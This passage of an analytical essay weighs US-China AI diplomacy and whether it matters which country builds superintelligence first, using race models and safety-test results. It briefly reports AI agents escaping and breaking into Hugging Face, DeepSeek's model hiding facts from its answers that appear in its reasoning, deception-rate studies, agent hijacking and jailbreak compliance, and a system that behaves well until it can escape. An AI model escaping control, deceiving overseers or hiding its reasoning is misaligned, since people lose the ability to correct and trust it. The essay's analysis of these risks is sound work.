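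Xi also gained prestige. Chinese reports present him alongside the American president as one of two leaders responsible for a global technology, and he promised nothing that visibly limits Chinese companies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought the meeting showed that the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. That would matter to Xi because many members of the next Congress want tougher controls. But the gains mostly concerned the future. Washington did not withdraw the new chip rule, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

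### Whether a small agreement can grow

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so Washington does not want to give up its lead and Beijing does not want an agreement that would preserve it. McGuire still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks. Chan, who is more optimistic about the channel, also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

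Verification is another obstacle. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not what a model is learning inside a data centre. Inspectors could count chips or measure electricity use, but they couldn't tell from either whether a company was training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. To find out more, they would need access to trade secrets and possibly military work.

Sisson does not expect a breakthrough either, but she thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Cold War history gives her view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, and agreed to limit some of their missiles in 1972. But the hotline may have contributed little to the later agreements. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962,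 giving them a reason to want all of these agreements.

The record between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. China suspended military communication in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The countries agreed to restore military communication only in November 2023. Officials from the two defence ministries have since resumed talks, and a new working group on preventing crises met in Washington on November 2 and 3, 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If Beijing treats an AI channel as a favour it can withdraw, the channel may fail in the kind of crisis where it would be useful.

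AI talks have made modest progress before. The Geneva meeting in May 2024 seemed to achieve nothing, but six months later Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. If Xi accepted what Bessent described in Shenzhen, the commitment now covers many more weapons. Each step was easy because neither country had to stop doing anything it wanted. The earlier talks lapsed when the American government changed, which suggests that a few friendly meetings are not enough to sustain talks like these.

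McGuire is probably right about limits on building stronger models, because these would affect who leads. Sisson's case is stronger on incident reporting, which both countries can improve without revealing much about their best systems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting even more modestly, with each government describing the risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. The first signs of progress would be routine steps, such as a published definition of an incident, a named office in each capital and an answered test message.

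### Whether another government would have held these talks

Biden and Trump disagreed about regulating AI at home, but both sent officials to discuss it with China, and both emphasised human control over weapons. This is some evidence that the president's party matters less in this area. However, Biden relied on diplomats and security officials, while Trump gave the work to his treasury secretary and linked it to trade. A Democratic president facing the incidents of 2026 would probably have pushed harder for compulsory reporting, as Biden did in 2023, and would have had less reason to depend on a personal friendship with Xi.

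It is harder to judge what another Chinese leader would have done, because Xi led China throughout. Almost any Chinese government would want to know whether an attack from America was an accident. But a country's type of government affects how much the other country can learn about its accidents without a channel. Both Americans and Chinese could read about the Hugging Face incident because the companies disclosed their incidents, outside researchers investigated and reporters asked questions. If agents escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou, the CAC could censor the news, and the company would have good reason to stay quiet. The United States may therefore need the channel more than China does, even though American accidents prompted it.

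## Would it matter which country built the most powerful AI first?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote both statements as signs of a belief that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. They think that if the United States acts on that belief, it might lose the race, the race might start a war, or humans might lose control of the superintelligence they build.

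Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and tests of much weaker AI.

### What a Chinese victory might mean

People who fear that China will build the most powerful AI first can have different outcomes in mind. China might use superintelligence to take over other countries. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system. Or the only result might be that the Communist Party becomes impossible to overthrow, which would be terrible for many Chinese people but would change little for Americans.

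China's record abroad gives limited support to the fear that it would try to conquer other countries. It has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has hundreds. It officially spends about 1.7% of GDP on its military, half the American share. But the People's Republic has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and it claims Taiwan. Until recently its navy was too weak for distant wars, which may be why it didn't fight any. Restraint can also end as a country grows stronger. In 1895 the United States had a small army and had rarely fought overseas, but it fought several major wars abroad in the next fifty years.

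### The case for an American lead

Dario Amodei mainly worries about permanent dictatorship. An autocrat today needs soldiers, police and censors, some of whom refuse to carry out the cruellest orders. Amodei argues that AI could replace these people, removing one of the few limits on repression. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals, and then share the benefits with countries that cooperate.

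Supporters of an American lead also argue that moral progress depends on the freedom to dissent. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, often because someone was free to criticise the accepted view. If superintelligence fixes a society's values for a very long time, it matters a great deal whether people can still revise them. A China run by the party might keep most people healthy and comfortable and still miss moral improvements that nobody has thought of yet. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but has elections and a free press, which suggests that the problem is the party's institutions and not Chinese values.

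The Chinese Communist Party might become less repressive if everyone knew that rebellion was impossible, because an article insulting Xi Jinping would no longer threaten it. But secure dictatorships have seldom relaxed much, and freedom to criticise a government is worth less when people cannot change it.

Another argument is that an American lead would be safer. Most research on how to control superintelligent AI comes from the United States and Britain, so an American laboratory may be more likely to know how to control such a system. A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, because China is behind now and would have only just overtaken the United States. Both countries would then be rushing at the most dangerous moment. The United States has a better chance of being far enough ahead to slow down.

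Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put most weight on this last point. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the leader could use some of its lead for safety research while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He argued that Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues doubt it would work out this way. China might attack before the United States finished, and afterwards Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner also assumed that American leaders would want to use their lead to work on safety, but a president can always say that the lead is still too small to give up. In September 2026, Trump asked American companies not to slow down even though they were months ahead.

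### Why the winner might matter less

If humans lost control of a superintelligent system, it would not matter which country had built it. A system built in the United States would endanger Americans too. Many of the people who worry most about AI therefore reject the race altogether, because they think it leads to the same disaster whichever country wins.

Even if a powerful AI stays under human control, someone has to decide what it does. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of the country that built it. He asked whether anyone had justified the belief that an American AGI would be better. Commenters pointed to American courts, newspapers, nonprofits and elections. A US government project, for example, would have to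 answer to Congress.

America's democratic protections depend on people's cooperation. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs officers to follow his orders, officials to run the country and workers to keep showing up. Some historians think that elites gave ordinary people the vote largely because they feared strikes and revolution. AI workers and military drones would not strike or revolt, so whoever controlled the first superintelligence could have less reason to respect elections than any earlier American leader. People who reach the top of politics or business also tend to like power. The danger that Amodei sees in China therefore exists in the United States too, though an American ruler would face many more obstacles at first.

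The balance looks different to people in other countries. The United States gives citizenship to hundreds of thousands of immigrants a year, while China naturalises almost nobody, so a system built to serve "Americans" would at least serve a group that foreigners can join. But the surveillance restriction that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans. In Gallup's polling of other countries, more people disapprove than approve of US leadership, and the same is true of Chinese leadership.

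It is also unclear which country would share the wealth from AI more fairly. China has limited the power of its billionaires and says it wants "common prosperity," but Xi has warned against "welfarism" that makes people lazy. The United States has long tolerated high inequality, but its voters could elect a different government if AI took their jobs, as long as elections still decided who governed.

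Comparisons of the two populations' values are largely inconclusive. In one comparison of 24 countries, Americans gave 1.44% of GDP to charity and Chinese people 0.03%, the lowest share. But the figures exclude help within families, and the Chinese state provides much of the country's welfare. In any case, average citizens probably wouldn't be the ones instructing a superintelligence.

### Whether Beijing would stop sooner

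A party that fears losing power has its own reason to restrain AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's elite, made this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Chinese leaders are very afraid that someone, perhaps even inside the party, will use AI to take power from it. He pointed to a Davos speech by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who in Shih's paraphrase said China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were.

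Shih expects the party to put people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with orders to stop the AI if necessary. He told Patel he was "all but certain" that at least one person at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. If he is right, even people who have very little trust in the party can expect it to resist an AI that threatens its rule.

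Beijing has also put other goals ahead of AI companies' growth. It kept out Nvidia's H200 chips and publicised rulings against dismissing workers replaced by AI. But the H200 decision protected Huawei, and we cannot infer from either measure what officials would do if a laboratory reported that its newest model was deceiving its testers.

The brakes Shih described may not suit that problem. When Patel asked what would make someone shut a model down, Shih's example was a model producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. Censors can see that kind of failure, but a system with the goal of escaping human control would have reason to behave well until it was too late to stop it. Shih also said that the party would invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek find chips, so he expects Beijing to speed up AI development while also restraining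 it.

American and Chinese engineers would also have different ways to report a dangerous system. An American engineer can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, and some have. A Chinese engineer has to warn superiors privately and hope that they pass the message on. Officials at Chernobyl had been afraid to report bad news, and China punished doctors in Wuhan who spoke openly about a new virus. Chinese leaders may be more willing than American ones to stop a dangerous system, but they may also be less likely to learn about it in time.

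### A worked example

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about racing, because they give them different weights. A simple formula shows how the weights interact. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts:

Value = (1 − p) × [w × U + (1 − w) × C]

Here p is the probability that humans lose control of AI, which has a value of zero no matter who caused it. If humans keep control, the United States leads with probability w and China leads with probability 1 − w. U is the value of an American lead, and C is the value of a Chinese lead.

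Suppose that p is 10%, a risk that many AI researchers consider plausible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, between 38% and 51% gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Suppose also that w is 80%, U is 1 and a Chinese lead would be worth 0.4. The value without a race is then 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 0.792.

Suppose that racing raises America's chance of leading from 80% to 90%. If racing added nothing to the 10% risk of losing control, the value would rise from 0.792 to 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 0.846. But racing also leaves less time for safety work. If the risk of losing control reaches 15.7%, the value falls back to 0.843 × 0.94, or about 0.792. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 5.7 percentage points of risk.

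| Worth of a Chinese lead (C) | Most added risk worth accepting if w rises from 80% to 90% | The same if w rises from 80% to 82% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than losing control) | 15.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 0 (as bad as losing control) | 10.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.4 | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.9 (almost as good as an American lead) | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

Two people can therefore have the same view of AI's dangers and reach opposite conclusions about racing. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring permanent tyranny can accept about ten times as much added risk as someone who expects it to be slightly worse than an American one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that a race could push officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control." If racing adds more than ten percentage points of risk, the formula supports it only for people who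 think a Chinese lead would be worse than losing control.

The last column may matter more than the choice of C. The further ahead the United States already is, the less racing can increase its chance of winning. Racing also gives China a reason to hurry. If Beijing responded by giving all its best chips to one laboratory, w might hardly change while p rose for everyone.

Reducing p, the risk of losing control of AI, can be as valuable as raising w. With C at 0.4, cutting p from 10% to just under 4% would do as much good as a perfectly safe race. Rendall and colleagues therefore want countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no government benefits if its rival fails at this. The United States did something similar in the Cold War by giving the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety techniques may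 be harder to share, because a method that makes a model reliably follow its developers' instructions also makes it more useful to them.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same p whichever country leads, so it understates the value of an American lead if American laboratories are better at safety. If the risk of losing control is 10% under an American lead but 20% under a Chinese one, the most added risk worth accepting doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points for the person who puts C at 0.9. If the party's fear of rivals made a Chinese lead safer, with a risk of 5%, the limit would fall to about half a point. For people who think the two governments would use AI about equally well, the main reason to prefer either country's lead is therefore the safety of its developers.

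It also ignores how far ahead the leader is. Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would reduce p, because the leader could pause development to do safety research. Racing might then add risk for a few years and remove more of it later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much safety research can be done in a few months, and on whether the leader really pauses. One person who replied to Tomás B. noted that the choice is rarely between American AGI and Chinese AGI. American policy is more likely to decide whether China builds AGI three months after the United States or a year after.

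The race could also lead to war, because a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent military advantage has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction than to start a war over it, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres while both have nuclear weapons. But they don't rule out war, especially if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the two countries could already go to war.

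The two sides might also end up with equally powerful systems, either because spies steal the leader's methods or because progress slows just before superintelligence. Being first would then bring no lasting advantage. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could find and destroy every missile in a rival's nuclear arsenal. If he is right, a country that came second could still defend itself, and C would measure life beside a more powerful China rather than life under Chinese rule.

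### Racing to the precipice

The formula takes the added risk as an input. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much risk competitors would choose to take.

In one model of a race to build powerful AI, each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by choosing less safety, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

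The results also depend on two other numbers. The first, μ, is the range of the teams' abilities. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little from carelessness. The second is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If U is 1, enmity equals 1 − C, so a person who values a Chinese lead at 0.4 has enmity of 0.6.

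Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, that level is μ ÷ (e × n), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If the result is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams with μ set at 1.

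| Enmity (e) | Matching value of C | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Hostility makes a disaster more likely in every column. In the worked example, a low value for C was a reason to accept danger in order to win, but when both teams hold that opinion, it creates the danger. An American president who says that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction may be giving a sincere reason to race, but if Chinese leaders think the same about an American victory, both countries will cut corners on safety.

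The risk also increases when teams know where they stand, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether carelessness would help, but once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take risks. Public tests showing that Chinese models are only months behind may therefore make both sides less careful, even though the same tests help governments find dangerous abilities.

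When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead in ability divided by its enmity. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, because a bigger lead allows more caution, but the lead has to come from ability. Keeping chips from China could widen it without making American companies less careful, whereas removing safety rules to go faster gives up the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

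The model is a limited guide to Washington and Beijing. It describes a single race for a single prize, in which teams can't make agreements or learn from small accidents. The teams also understand the risk and choose it deliberately. Real leaders may instead believe that their own AI is perfectly safe and be even more careless than the model predicts, or voters may force them to be more careful.

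### Tests of Chinese and American models

If American AI is safer, tests should show some sign of it. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's models did much worse than American ones on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak," a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American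 models.

Later results are more mixed. In November 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. But it also appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies evidently differ from one another, and some may be improving.

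CAISI has a stated role in advancing American leadership in AI, and it chose the comparisons. Its measurements could still be right, but independent laboratories should repeat them. The gap also doesn't show that American models are secure. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

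Part of the gap comes from different business models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add filters, watch for abuse and fix weaknesses later. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in developing a cyberattack. CAISI reported that this was better than GLM-5.2's score. The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." An American open-weight model with the same skills would create the same risk, but Chinese companies publish more of their best models.

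All these tests measure how easily someone can hijack a model, but even a model that is very hard to hijack might still escape human control. The best-documented escapes of 2026 involved American models, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. These incidents show that strong results on security tests don't rule out loss of control. They don't show that Chinese models are safer, because American laboratories had the most capable agents and disclosed what happened.

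The models may not be independent of one another. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks, since Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking. If the accusation is right, some of what looks like Chinese caution about hacking comes from what was missing in the American model's outputs.

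### What developers do about safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against reckless AI development, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Musk's xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The panel used 35 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects whistleblowers and has a plan for controlling AI more capable than people. No company got better than a D for its plans to control such AI.

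These grades somewhat support the case for an American lead, because the three best companies are all American. But two large American companies did no better than DeepSeek, so it would matter which American company came first. Companies also score higher on the index for publishing their policies. A Chinese company that has to satisfy the CAC before releasing a chatbot has less reason to write a voluntary safety plan in English, although the CAC's tests mostly concern other risks.

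China has an AI safety community, although some of those who replied to Tomás B. doubted it. One asked where to find Chinese equivalents of testing groups such as METR, and of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton who warn about extinction. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Hinton and others in a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including loss of control. The Chinese community is smaller and less public, and the lack of open resignations from Chinese laboratories may reflect the danger of protesting more than what employees think.

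This evidence shifts the worked example only slightly in favour of an American lead, because it suggests that p would be somewhat higher if China led today. It is much less relevant to a future in which China has overtaken the United States, because Chinese laboratories would by then have more money, more researchers and probably more experience of accidents.

### Censorship and deception

Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than American ones. American companies also restrict what their models say, such as how to make illegal drugs, and their models often describe both sides of a controversy cautiously. But no American law requires a company to protect the reputation of the party in power. Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" put political pressure on companies that sell to the federal government, but the order is much weaker than a rule that covers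 every public chatbot.

Some people worry that censorship teaches a model to deceive. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek's model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its private reasoning with its final answers. The model often mentioned sensitive facts in its reasoning, then left them out of its answer or reworded them. If training rewards a model for hiding facts about Tiananmen, it might later use that skill to hide other things from its developers.

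So far, deception tests don't support this. In one comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%, while OpenAI's two open models had rates of about 47% and 59%. That test measured how often models deceived. LieCraft, a game in which players have hidden roles, comes closer to measuring how well they deceive. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver in that game and OpenAI's GPT-4o was second, ahead of every Chinese model tested.

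The LieCraft models are old, and we can infer little from the two open OpenAI models about what the company sells to most customers. Stronger models also tend to be better at most games, including those that reward lying. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without political censorship, then compare how much the copies deceived people about unrelated subjects.

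Censorship matters more for C than for p. Today, a model that avoids talking about Tiananmen is irritating. But if most people relied on a superintelligent system for news, teaching and advice, a government that controlled its answers could decide what they knew about their own history. A Chinese lead would then give the Chinese Communist Party influence over people it does not govern. The extent of that influence would depend on whether other countries could run different systems, or download a Chinese model and remove the censorship.

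### Who would control the winning system

In China, Xi or his successor would decide whether to race and, later, whom the system should obey. In the United States, a president could start a race, with some help from Congress, by giving companies money, land and electricity and by removing rules. He would gain support from an industry that wants all of these, and most of the danger would come after he had left office. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that lobby for a race to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and stood to profit from the response.

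It is less clear who would control an American superintelligence. A company would have built it, but the government would be unlikely to leave such an important weapon in private hands. Pete Hegseth has already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply a much weaker system. The person in charge could be a president who accepts legal limits, a president with little respect for courts, or an unelected chief executive. People who favour an American lead often compare American institutions at their best with Chinese institutions under Xi.

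To include this doubt in the worked example, suppose an American lead would be worth 1 under one possible president and 0.4 under another, and each is equally likely to be in office. U then falls to the average, 0.7. If a Chinese lead is still worth 0.4, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4 points of risk, compared with 5.7 points before. China could also have a better or worse leader than expected, but it has no scheduled election that could replace him.

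Elections make the value of an American lead harder to predict, but they also give Americans a chance to correct a mistake. That chance matters a lot if superintelligence develops over ten years. If it arrives within a single presidential term, who is president at the time may matter more than the democratic system that elected them.
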